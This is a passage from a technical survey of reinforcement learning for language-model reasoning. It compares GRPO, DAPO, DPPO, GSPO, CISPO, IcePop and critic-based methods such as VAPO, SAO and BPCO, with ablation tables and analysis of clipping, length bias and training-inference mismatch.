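The baseline is the true success probability, 0.9. Dividing by length gives the short success a hundred times the weight of the others, so the update raises its probability sharply. Most of that increase comes from the long success, which started with the most probability. The long success loses so much that the probability of failure rises slightly. Without the division, the same update would lower the probability of failure. Schwab calculates that, in this example, failure becomes more likely only when the length ratio is above about 33.

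Dividing by length also makes the expected gradient depend on the baseline. The earlier proof relied on the probabilities of all answers adding up to 1, whatever the model's weights are. Once each probability is multiplied by its own factor of 1/|y|, the sum is no longer constant. Still, the division isn't harmful in every run. In one of Schwab's simulations, training with the division first lost reward, then recovered and overtook training without it.

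### Entropy collapse and the limit on rare tokens

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In the first DAPO experiments, entropy fell quickly with both PPO and GRPO, and answers to the same prompt became nearly identical. Nearly identical answers get the same score, so their group provides no training signal, and the model stops sampling alternatives that might work better. This problem shows up in the logs as a steep early drop in entropy.

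Reinforcing correct answers tends to reduce variety, and PPO's clipping makes this worse. With ε = 0.2, the gradient on a token with a positive advantage stops once its probability has risen by 20%. A token that starts at 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012 before the next round of sampling, and would need 22 rounds to reach 0.5 even if clipping were the only constraint. A token that starts at 0.9 can approach certainty in a single round, because its limit would be 1.08. Clipping therefore slows the reinforcement of unusual first steps towards a correct answer, but not of common ones.

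DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28, a change it calls Clip-Higher, and keeps the lower limit at 0.2 because a looser one would let training push the probability of rare tokens to zero. In ByteDance's run, entropy stopped collapsing and AIME accuracy rose from 36% to 38%, even though a token with probability 0.01 can still rise only to 0.0128 in one round and would need 16 rounds to reach 0.5.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a limit on ratios is the wrong kind of limit. If a token goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, but it has taken only about 0.01 of the total probability. If another goes from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, so PPO doesn't clip it, though 0.19 of the probability has moved elsewhere. Their method, DPPO, limits the absolute change:

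|π(token) − μ(token)| ≤ δ

μ is the token's probability when the model wrote the answer. The gradient stops only if the token has passed the limit and the update would push it further. The table shows where the gradient stops under each rule, with δ = 0.1 as an example.

| Rule | Range for a token at 0.01 | Range for a token at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Clip at 0.2 both ways | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0.72 to 1 |
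| DAPO, 0.2 down and 0.28 up | 0.008 to 0.0128 | 0.72 to 1 |
| DPPO, δ = 0.1 | 0 to 0.11 | 0.8 to 1 |

The absolute limit leaves rare tokens much freer and holds common ones more tightly.

Qi and colleagues tested which clipping limit matters by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and removing the upper limit, the lower limit, or both for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, until entropy collapsed and the reward fell. Removing both gave fast and stable learning. So the upper limit does reduce variety, as DAPO's developers argued, but most of the speedup came from letting the probabilities of rare tokens fall further.

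In larger runs, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and stayed stable in all five settings, which included models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. Researchers have not settled on the best way to measure how much the policy changes. DPPO uses a token's probability ratio to decide whether an update moves its probability further from the old value, and *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) replaces that test too. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) treats PPO, DAPO and DPPO as one family and finds that results depend heavily on the measure of distance.

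### Unfinished answers and unused groups

Every run limits answer length, and an answer that hits the limit is usually scored as wrong because it has no final result. Some of these answers were on the way to a correct result, so this scoring penalizes sound reasoning just for being long. The ByteDance team first tried leaving such answers out of the loss, and accuracy rose from 30% to 36%.

They also added a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480 tokens, the maximum. An answer of 18,432 tokens, for example, loses 0.5. This gives the model some warning before the cut-off, whereas a fixed penalty at the limit would be the same for an answer one token too long as for an endless loop.

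Pardinas and colleagues use a similar penalty but scale it by the share of correct answers in the group. A correct answer to a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time receives a quarter of the penalty, so long answers to hard problems are penalized less. They always apply the full penalty to an answer cut off at the length limit, because otherwise the model could learn to write until it reaches the limit. Leaving unfinished answers out of the loss removes noise but also the pressure to finish.

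DAPO's last addition, dynamic sampling, discards groups in which every answer gets the same score and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Without it, the gradient gets noisier as such groups become more common. The problem appears in the logs as a rising share of prompts with only correct answers. Dynamic sampling has to generate more answers, but total training time hardly changed in ByteDance's runs, because the slowest answers take up most of the sampling time and the model needed fewer steps.

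The ByteDance team added its corrections one after another and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME each time:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + leave out unfinished answers | 36% |
| + higher upper clip | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling had the largest gain, but it was added last, and the gains might differ if the techniques were added in another order. Averaging over all tokens added one point, though its main benefits, according to the paper, were steadier training and healthier growth in response length. The 50% was a strong result for an open recipe in March 2025, but it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

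The corrections have stayed relevant longer than the scores. The recipe from Pardinas and colleagues in 2026 still uses the higher upper clip and dynamic sampling. They warn that when training covers several subjects, harder subjects lose more of their groups as a side effect and make up a smaller share of the training data than planned.

### Two programs, two probabilities

Large training systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order their calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The full importance ratio then has two factors:

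π_train,new / π_sample,old = (π_train,new / π_train,old) × (π_train,old / π_sample,old)

The first factor measures how much training has changed the policy since sampling, so it equals 1 at the first update. The second measures the mismatch between the two programs and can differ from 1 even then, so data that looks on-policy is slightly off-policy.

The mismatch is worst in mixture-of-experts models, where a router at each layer sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the router selects, so the token passes through different weights.

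Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why rare tokens cause most of the trouble. If p is the training program's probability for a token and k is the mismatch factor, then

k = p + (1 − p) e^ε

where e^ε is the training program's odds for the token divided by the sampling program's odds. Suppose the odds differ by a factor of 3. For a token with p = 0.99, k is 1.02. For a token with p = 0.01, it is 2.98. Yu and colleagues measured ε across a wide range of confidence and found that its spread hardly changed. So the disagreement is about equally large everywhere, but it produces large ratios only for tokens that the model considered unlikely.

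Multiplying each token's gradient by the exact k would correct its next-token probability, but a few huge values of k would dominate the update. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculate that the exact correction makes the bound on the gradient's error more than twenty times as large as it is without correction.

The gap can also compound. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), on Ant Group's trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, proves that under certain conditions the gap grows by at least a constant factor with each update. In runs without a proper limit on updates, Qi and colleagues saw it widen steadily before the reward collapsed. The gap is therefore worth logging directly. *AIS* (2026) tracks the KL divergence between the two programs and the average difference in token probability, and finds that both change over a run when the sampling program uses low-precision numbers.

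One remedy is to reduce the mismatch between the sampling and training programs. Pardinas and colleagues compute the model's final layer at higher precision in both. For mixture-of-experts models, developers can record which experts handled each token and reuse them during training. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two versions of this routing replay. The first replays the choices of the training program's old policy, which removes routing changes caused by updates. The second replays the sampling program's choices, which also removes routing differences between the two programs. Both versions need extra memory and communication.

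### One ratio for the whole answer

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that routing also changes with the weights. After a single update to a 30-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer were different. These changes make token-level ratios swing widely for reasons that have little to do with learning. *What Broke & Why* reports that a run training a mixture-of-experts model with plain GRPO failed at step 10.

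Zheng and colleagues argue that since the reward belongs to the whole answer, the ratio should too. Their method, GSPO, uses

s = (π_new(y) / π_old(y))^(1/|y|)

GSPO uses the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios, so random swings in individual tokens largely cancel. It either keeps or clips the entire answer.

If ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer have a ratio of 1.2 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the whole answer has become 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as likely. GSPO's ratio, s, is only 1.0018, so the clipping range must be tiny. Zheng and colleagues let s fall to 0.0003 below 1 or rise to 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 in their GRPO runs. GSPO would therefore clip this answer if its advantage were positive. A range of 0.2 would effectively set no limit, because s would reach 1.2 only if the answer had become about 10⁷⁹ times as likely.

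GSPO's results support it better than the argument from importance sampling does. The correct importance weight for the answer in the example is 6.2, but GSPO uses 1.0018. Because GSPO clips at such small changes, its ratio mostly determines which answers to leave out. Token-level ratios aren't fully correct either. Yu and colleagues note that these ratios correct for the change in each token's probability but not for the change in the probability of reaching its prefix.

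On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, GSPO trained stably without routing replay and learned faster than GRPO, which needed replay to converge. GSPO also clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Averaging the token ratios may matter more than clipping whole answers. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that using their geometric mean improved stability whether clipping applied to tokens or to answers.

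However, GSPO brings back the length bias. Its gradient contains a factor of 1/|y|, so tokens in long wrong answers again get a weaker penalty. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that this bias matters more in GSPO than in GRPO, where the contributions of right and wrong answers usually balance.

### Capping the weight or dropping the token

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, took another route for its M1 model. PPO's clipping removes a token's gradient altogether once the token passes the limit. MiniMax's CISPO caps the importance ratio and keeps the gradient:

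capped ratio × A × ∇log π(token)

Suppose a rare token has a positive advantage and its probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.03. PPO would have stopped reinforcing it at 0.012, but CISPO continues with its weight capped. This is meant to keep the model learning from the unlikely tokens that often begin a new line of reasoning. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), CISPO matched DAPO's AIME accuracy on Qwen2.5-32B in half the training steps, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) still uses it.

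CISPO has a weakness: it limits the strength of each update but not how far a token's probability can move in total. Qi and colleagues tested it on 1,460 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a stable method should reach nearly 100%. CISPO's reward rose and then collapsed, as it also did in one of their 30-billion-parameter runs. However, MiniMax has trained models with CISPO without this collapse.

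IcePop, which was used to train Ring-1T, multiplies a token's gradient by the mismatch factor k if k lies between 0.5 and 5. Otherwise it drops the token, on the view that such a large disagreement makes the gradient untrustworthy. Ordinary clipping separately handles the change in the policy since sampling.

Yu and colleagues compared these methods on three mixture-of-experts models, training each on GSM8K with three random seeds. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. "Capped ratio" means replacing k with 2 whenever k exceeds 2. Their own method, CIS, caps k at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which is about 3.3 for a token with p = 0.01 and 1.02 for one with p = 0.99.

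| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Capped ratio | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

On the first model, IcePop and CIS clearly beat no correction. On the other two, most gaps are below one point, about the size of the variation between seeds. GSPO did not help the smallest model but came second on the largest, which is also the closest to the models GSPO was built for. Only CIS ranks consistently well, but its designers ran the comparison. The training problems were also easy, since the largest model already solved 95% of GSM8K before training.

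A tight cap can be much worse than no correction. When Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 on the smallest model, average accuracy fell from 31.4% to 8.9%. The tighter cap affected about 4% of tokens, roughly as many as CIS did, but most of the weight it removed came from unlikely tokens. Qi and colleagues also found that capping ratios made runs collapse sooner, and they suspect the same cause. Ratio clipping, fixed caps and exact correction share the problem that a token's ratio depends as much on how rare the token is as on how much has changed.

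Researchers disagree about which probabilities to measure the policy's change from. Many programs recompute the old probabilities with the training software and apply the clipping to those, as IcePop does. When Qi and colleagues switched a stable DPPO run to recomputed probabilities, it collapsed. They conclude that the limit must start from the probabilities the sampling program used, which also saves about 25% of the training compute. Their result doesn't rule out IcePop's approach, because IcePop corrects separately for the mismatch between the sampling and training software.

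### Which updates cause the collapse?

Qi and colleagues also looked for the smallest change that would keep training stable. They started with a method that had no clipping and reliably collapsed on the 1,460 problems. Training became stable when they blocked just the updates to tokens that were in answers with a negative advantage and had already fallen in probability by 0.5 or more since sampling. These updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. Blocking only the updates to tokens that had fallen by 0.8 or more didn't prevent the collapse.

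A likely reason is that a negative update lowers a token's probability without specifically raising that of a better one. If training reduces a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the other 0.6 goes to tokens that may never have appeared in a correct answer. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalizing tokens to which the model gave high probability damages what it has already learned. Many of these tokens are good, such as those in a correct line of algebra in an answer that fails later.

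The evidence favours a hard limit on large drops in the probability of likely tokens over a smaller weight for every wrong answer. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, training on correct answers alone improved faster at first but fell behind as the model's outputs became less varied. In the clipping experiment above, letting the probability of rare tokens fall freely sped up learning.

### When does a KL penalty help?

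Most of the recipes here don't use a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards a frozen earlier copy, to stabilise training. Liu and colleagues explain that in preference training the penalty mainly keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model learned to score. A rule-based verifier stays accurate however far the policy moves, so the penalty isn't needed for this, and dropping it saves the memory and computation for the frozen copy. *DAPO* adds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

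By this argument, the penalty should help most when a learned reward model gives the score, or when the verifier has gaps the policy could learn to exploit. Practice doesn't follow this exactly, since Ring-1T's developers set the penalty to zero both in the reasoning stage and in a later stage that used human preferences.

The penalty also measures the wrong distance for these failures. It measures how far the policy has moved from a copy saved before the run, while clipping and DPPO measure how far it has moved from the version that wrote the current batch. A policy can stay fairly close to its starting point on average and still change the probabilities of a few tokens destructively in one round.

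### Which of these failures would a critic prevent?

The length bias would remain. PPO's formula sums over tokens and has no such bias, but Liu and colleagues checked five open-source PPO implementations, and all of them divided by the answer's length. The error predates GRPO. Entropy collapse would also remain, since the ByteDance team saw it with both PPO and GRPO.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tested the effect of clipping directly by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 1,460 problems, this time with a critic. With PPO's ratio clipping and λ = 1, the reward rose and then collapsed. Training was stable with the same critic when DPPO's absolute limit replaced the clipping.

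A critic would solve the problem of groups without signal, because the baseline would no longer come from the other answers in the group. It also offers another way to handle unfinished answers. Shen and colleagues note that the critic's prediction at the cut-off can replace the missing reward, so a promising answer doesn't have to count as a failure.

In principle, an accurate critic with a smaller λ could also prevent some of the destructive negative updates by placing most of the penalty on the step where the answer went wrong. The collapse at λ = 1 doesn't test this, because the critic was then only a baseline. But when Qi, Zhou and Lee lowered λ to 0.99, the run that DPPO had stabilised became unstable again, this time because errors in the critic's predictions entered the advantages.

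## How have critics been made to work for language models?

Since April 2025, several teams have trained critics that match or beat group baselines. They built on the fixes in VC-PPO, which trains the critic before the policy and uses the observed reward as the critic's target. Some later changes adjust how much the policy relies on the critic's predictions, and others make those predictions more accurate.

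### Matching λ to the length of the answer

A fixed λ below 1 gives the final reward much less weight at the start of a long answer than at the start of a short one. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, therefore made λ depend on the length T of each answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αT)

where α is a constant. GAE's weights 1, λ, λ², … add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which is now αT. A token's advantage therefore depends mostly on how the critic's predictions change over the next αT tokens, a fixed share of the answer. The final reward's weight at the first token is about (1 − 1/(αT))^T, which is close to exp(−1/α) whatever the length.

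That weight is still only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at α = 0.05, the value Yue and colleagues used. In a 16,000-token answer, λ is then 0.99875 and each advantage covers roughly the next 800 tokens, compared with 20 at λ = 0.95. Early tokens still get almost all their credit from the critic's predictions, but over a longer stretch of text. Two recipes from 2026 use a larger α. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (BPCO), by Qi and colleagues, uses α = 0.4, which raises the reward's weight to 0.08. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (SAO), by Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), uses α = 1.5, which raises it to 0.51.

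The best values of λ may lie very close to 1. On a set of reasoning puzzles, Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888, which gives the reward a weight of 0.4 at the first token of an 8,192-token answer. The smaller value clearly raised the training reward. At λ = 0.99 the same weight would be about 10⁻³⁶, so testing only 0.95, 0.99 and 1 can miss the most useful settings.

VAPO reached 60.4% on the 2024 AIME in April 2025, starting from Qwen2.5-32B. DAPO had reached 50% from the same base model, and VAPO matched that score with 60% as many updates. Three VAPO runs all peaked at 60% to 61%. These scores are long out of date: Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, report 94% on the 2026 AIME for a model with one billion parameters. VAPO's ablations are still informative. Yue and colleagues removed each of its seven changes to PPO in turn:

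| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11% |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33% |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45% |
| VAPO without the higher upper clip | 46% |
| VAPO without averaging over all tokens | 53% |
| VAPO without extra training on correct answers | 54% |
| VAPO without sampling groups | 55% |
| Full VAPO | 60% |

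The seven losses add up to 123 points, but VAPO is only 55 points better than ordinary PPO, so the changes depend heavily on one another. The run that dropped to 33% also helps with a question that the VC-PPO experiments left open. Its critic had a separate round of training but then learned from targets that mixed in its own predictions. The drop suggests that such targets harm even a critic with a good start.

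The critic explains only part of VAPO's lead over DAPO. VAPO also trains the model directly on its correct answers, as rejection sampling does, which DAPO doesn't do. Without this step, the lead shrinks from 10 points to 4. VAPO still samples 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, because this worked better than sampling one answer to each of 8,192 prompts. It therefore doesn't use a critic's ability to provide a baseline for a single answer.

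### Training on each trajectory as it arrives

Sampling a single answer per prompt is most useful for training agents, whose episodes vary widely in length. In asynchronous training, some processors keep generating episodes while others update the policy. Computing a group baseline requires every reward in the group, so finished episodes have to wait for the slowest one. If seven of eight coding episodes take ten minutes and the eighth takes two hours, the policy may change many times before the first seven can be used.

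SAO, which appeared in July 2026 and which the GLM team used to train GLM-5.2, avoids the wait. It samples one trajectory per prompt and trains on it as soon as it ends. The baseline then comes from a critic, which Hou and colleagues changed in several ways:

- They trained it on a much larger collection of trajectories before reinforcement learning began.
- They updated it twice for every policy update, so that it could keep up with the policy.
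- They froze its attention layers, where the gradients were large and unstable, and trained only the expert layers.
- They made GAE skip the text that tools return. The last token of one action connects directly to the first token of the next, and the change in value between them counts towards the earlier action.

Without the last change, GAE would also measure how the critic's predictions vary from token to token within a tool's output, even though the model did not choose those tokens.

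SAO also masks, or drops, any token whose probability has changed too much since sampling. Hou and colleagues tested GRPO with and without this masking. All runs used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and batches of 128 trajectories of up to 128,000 tokens. The mathematics tasks allowed Python, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

| Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with masking | SAO |
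|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.2% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 54.8% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 76.0% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 55.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 27.0% | 29.8% |

Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and its scores come from before the collapse. On AIME 2025, masking accounts for 9.3 points of SAO's 13.1-point lead over plain GRPO. The other 3.8 points are SAO's lead over GRPO with masking, and they better measure what the critic and the single trajectories add. On SWE-bench Verified, that lead is 2.8 points. SAO and GRPO with masking stayed close for roughly the first 400 updates before SAO moved ahead.

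Training on single trajectories requires a good baseline. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the mean of each prompt's last eight rewards, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 79.8%, slightly below the 80.4% from before reinforcement learning. The individual repairs to the critic had less consistent effects. Training the attention layers too lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on AIME 2025 but only 0.3 on BeyondAIME, while updating the critic only once per policy update lowered it by 2.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. After 400 updates, predicting one value per turn scored at least 2.5 points lower on AIME 2025 than predicting one per token.

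SAO's pretrained critic is not public. In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method without it. They started the critic as a copy of a 4-billion-parameter policy and trained it alone for only ten steps before updating the policy. At that point, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on mathematics and −5 on tool use, far worse than predicting a constant. On mathematics without tools, the critic version trailed GRPO by 11.1 points after 200 updates and by 1.7 after 500. With a Python tool, it trailed by 6.0 points after 100 updates but led by 1.4 after 500.

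Bai and colleagues' remedy is to train the policy with GRPO's group-based advantages until the critic is accurate enough, then switch to single trajectories. This removed most or all of the early deficit and raised later scores. Another remedy is to share trained critics, as Prignano and colleagues did in November 2026 when they released the value model from Limite's training.

Hou and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to smaller models, shorter tasks, or tasks that give rewards more often.

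### Building a stable critic one step at a time

VAPO and SAO each introduced many changes at once. Qi and colleagues instead built BPCO one change at a time, using the 1,460 solvable problems from their clipping experiments. They first replaced PPO's clipping with DPPO, which stopped the collapse at λ = 1 without fixing the critic. Some failures that researchers have blamed on critics may therefore come from clipping. Qi and colleagues then tested fixes to the critic at λ = 0.99, where training was still unstable.

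They next restricted the predictions to the range of possible rewards. A critic's output layer can normally produce any number, and this one predicted values below 0 and above 1. If a critic predicts 1.3 for an answer that turns out to be correct, the advantage at λ = 1 is −0.3, so training discourages a correct answer. BPCO converts the raw output z into

V̂ = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π

which always lies between 0 and 1. This removed the extreme predictions and let the training reward approach 1.

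VC-PPO uses the observed reward as the critic's target, which made learning faster and steadier. The change also corrected the explained variance, which had been misleading. With the old targets, it had quickly risen almost to 1, but only because those targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions.

Many PPO programs also normalise advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the policy solves 99% of the problems and the critic correctly predicts 0.99. The advantages are +0.01 for correct answers and −0.99 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Dividing by it makes the update about ten times as large when there is little left to learn. If the mean is positive, subtracting it can also turn a small positive advantage negative. When Qi and colleagues stopped normalising, the training reward stayed about the same, but accuracy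 improved on the 2025 AIME, which was not in the training data.

The last component was the length-adaptive λ. With it, the model learned faster than with λ = 1 and avoided most of the later decline in AIME accuracy that Qi and colleagues saw with λ = 0.99.

They then compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO, using DPPO and the same number of trajectories for both. BPCO sampled one answer per prompt and Dr. GRPO sampled 16. BPCO did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 problems. Of two 30-billion-parameter models, it did better with one and about as well with the other. On open-ended questions that another model graded against a rubric, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

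A third method in these tests also used observed-reward targets for its critic and a length-adaptive λ, but it left the predictions unbounded and normalised the advantages. It did worse than BPCO throughout, and on one of the larger models its AIME accuracy stopped improving after 100 updates. In separate tests on the 40,000 problems, bounding the predictions helped more than dropping the normalisation.

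Qi and colleagues note that their evidence covers only mathematics and rubrics, and that BPCO requires a known range of rewards.

### Changing what the critic learns from

DAPO's developers tried leaving answers that hit the length limit out of the policy's loss. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a critic should still learn from them. Suppose half the answers to a prompt hit the limit and score 0, and 60% of the rest are correct. A critic that learns from all the answers predicts 0.3, so finished answers have an average advantage of +0.3 and training encourages the model to finish. If the critic learns only from finished answers, it predicts 0.6. Their average advantage is then zero, and nothing discourages the model from hitting the limit. In a coding run that left unfinished answers out of both the policy's and the critic's losses, almost every answer eventually hit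 the limit.

EasyPPO also divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, so that prompts with widely varying rewards don't dominate the critic's training. It splits each batch into four critic updates, so that gradient clipping triggered by one extreme answer shrinks the update from only a quarter of the batch. In three coding runs with different random seeds, EasyPPO never collapsed, while PPO with only the rule for unfinished answers collapsed twice. EasyPPO's best scores on coding, mathematics and search tasks were 1.5 to 3.7 points above ordinary PPO's. But Zhou and colleagues compared it only with other critic-based methods, and it needs groups of 16 or 32 answers to estimate the standard deviations.

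Zhou and colleagues note that JustRL II, a 2026 recipe for small models with long answers, leaves length penalties out of the critic's training. The critic's prediction can then remain an estimate of the chance of success alone.

*Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the critic's single output with probabilities for 101 small intervals that cover the range of values. The prediction is the probability-weighted average of the intervals, and the training target is a narrow bell curve around the observed reward. On five mathematics competitions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this critic averaged 18.7%, against 15.9% for ordinary PPO and 16.0% for DAPO. Putting the whole target in one interval gave 14.9%, and a critic that classified answers as right or wrong gave 15.5%. The benefit therefore seems to come from spreading the target over neighbouring intervals rather than from classification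 alone.

The new critic also had a 19% lower squared error on partial answers to AIME problems. Under it, correct answers received advantages of about +0.46 and wrong answers about −0.46, compared with +0.23 and −0.60 under the old critic. The paper treats this change as a further improvement, but equal sizes are right only if about half the answers are correct, because an accurate critic's advantages average zero. The experiments covered only Qwen models with 4 to 7 billion parameters.

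An ordinary critic predicts the value of each prefix separately. Wang and colleagues built one that predicts how each token changes the value. By Bayes' rule, a token changes the log-odds of success by

log(P(token | success) / P(token | failure))

In the multiplication example, writing "68" raises the value from 0.6 to 0.9, so the odds of success rise from 1.5 to 9. The token is therefore six times as likely in answers that succeed as in answers that fail. Wang and colleagues' critic outputs one number per token, adds them up, and converts the total into a probability. It was only slightly better than an ordinary critic at predicting whether the chance of success would rise or fall. But average scores on reasoning benchmarks were 7.0 points higher than with PPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points higher for an 8-billion-parameter model.

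### Critics that see more than the policy

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy must not have, such as the reference answer. Robotics researchers had already trained such privileged critics in simulators. As with any baseline, the gradient at λ = 1 stays unbiased if the extra information is independent of the next token, given the prefix. The critic can therefore use the reference answer and other attempts at the same prompt, but not the current answer's reward, later tokens or later tool feedback. To test the effect of violating this condition, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, gave one critic the whole answer and its reward. The critic learned to repeat the reward, so its training loss fell to zero, but its predictions had no correlation with the token-level values from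 their best critic.

The permitted information can make the values much easier to learn. To judge a half-filled Sudoku grid, an ordinary critic almost has to solve the puzzle, while a critic given the solution only has to compare the grid with it. A perfect critic would not benefit, because the prompt already determines the reference answer and the results of other attempts don't change the policy's true chance of success.

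Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI tested privileged critics in four experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model. They kept λ = 1, so a better critic could help only by making the gradient less noisy.

| Task | Answers per prompt | Extra information | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 1 | Reference answer | The ordinary critic's run levelled off earlier |
| Reasoning puzzles | 8 | Reference answer | Both critics beat the group mean; the privileged one was slightly better |
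| Predicting program inputs and outputs | 4 | The other three answers and their rewards | The ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean; the privileged one did better |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | The solved grid | Largest gain over the ordinary critic, which did worse than the group mean |

The privileged critic's runs ended with the highest reward in all four cases, though these rewards come from the training tasks, not a separate test. The gain over the ordinary critic was largest where explained variance improved most.

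Other experiments with privileged critics had mixed results. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* found that much higher explained variance brought almost no gain in accuracy. In Qi and colleagues' small test, showing the critic the reference answer sped up learning, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME peaked earlier and then fell. Showing it the answer did help on the larger collection of 40,000 problems. On the rubric task, showing the critic the rubric raised explained variance but did not improve the policy.

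Venkatraman and colleagues also combined the critic with a group baseline in a method called TETHER:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × mean reward of the other answers + ρ × V̂(prefix)

The weight ρ starts at 0, so training begins with the group baseline. After each batch, the method finds the ρ that would have best predicted its rewards and moves the weight towards it. Using the new ρ only on later batches keeps the baseline independent of the rewards it is subtracted from. For answer A in the multiplication example, the other three answers all failed, so their mean reward is 0. If the critic gives 0.6 at the prefix "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 =" and ρ is 0.5, the baseline there is 0.3.

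TETHER beat the ordinary critic on reasoning puzzles, program prediction, Sudoku and formal proofs. It beat the group mean on reasoning puzzles and proofs, matched it on program prediction, and did worse on Sudoku. Yet the fitted ρ was highest on Sudoku, so the critic eventually predicted rewards well there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the ordinary critic's early errors had already slowed the policy's progress.

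### Learning values from other attempts

In November 2026, Manvi and colleagues went much further in showing the critic other attempts. They collected 32 graded answers per problem and trained a critic to judge a prefix of one answer after reading the others and their rewards. From these, the critic can infer what the right answer probably is and which approaches this policy tends to get right. A critic that saw only the reference answer learned less well. Doubling the number of attempts lowered the prediction loss by about 10%.

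The new critic was much more accurate on individual prefixes. In the middle third of an answer, its average squared error was 0.12, compared with 0.29 for an ordinary critic. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25, so the ordinary critic did worse there than a constant guess. But the test covered only 16 answers, and the reference values came from eight continuations per prefix, so sampling noise can add about 0.03 to the error.

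Manvi and colleagues then fixed the critic and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on 1,024 new answers:

| Method | λ | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 9.5% | 72.4% |
| GRPO | – | 19.0% | 79.6% |
| PPO, ordinary critic | 0.99 | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| PPO, ordinary critic | 0 | 11.5% | 71.5% |
| PPO, in-context critic | 0.99 | 16.6% | 79.8% |
| PPO, in-context critic | 0 | 29.3% | 84.7% |

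At λ = 0, a token's credit is the change in the critic's prediction. Training this way with the ordinary critic gave almost no improvement, but with the in-context critic it beat GRPO by 10 points on AIME 2025.

The two critics did about equally well at λ = 0.99. Manvi and colleagues attribute this to a high λ relying on the observed reward, which hides the critic's detail. That can't be the whole explanation for long answers, because at λ = 0.99 the reward hardly affects the credit given to early tokens. The main difference from λ = 0 is that each token also gets credit for changes in the critic's estimates over the next hundred tokens or so, which may blur the credit for individual steps.

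The comparison with GRPO counts only the 1,024 new answers. The critic had already learned from a much larger set, probably more than a million graded answers, which the GRPO run did not use. Manvi and colleagues also note that they tested one small model on mathematics, in a single round of training with a fixed critic. In repeated rounds, the policy would change and the critic would have to be updated to match.

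### What the extra network costs

The in-context critic needs a very long context window because its input could approach a million tokens with 32 answers of up to 32,000 tokens each. Simpler critics also require substantial hardware. Venkatraman and colleagues added two machines with eight graphics processors each, one to train the critic and one to run it. For the reasoning puzzles with eight answers per prompt, this doubled the number of machines from two to four.

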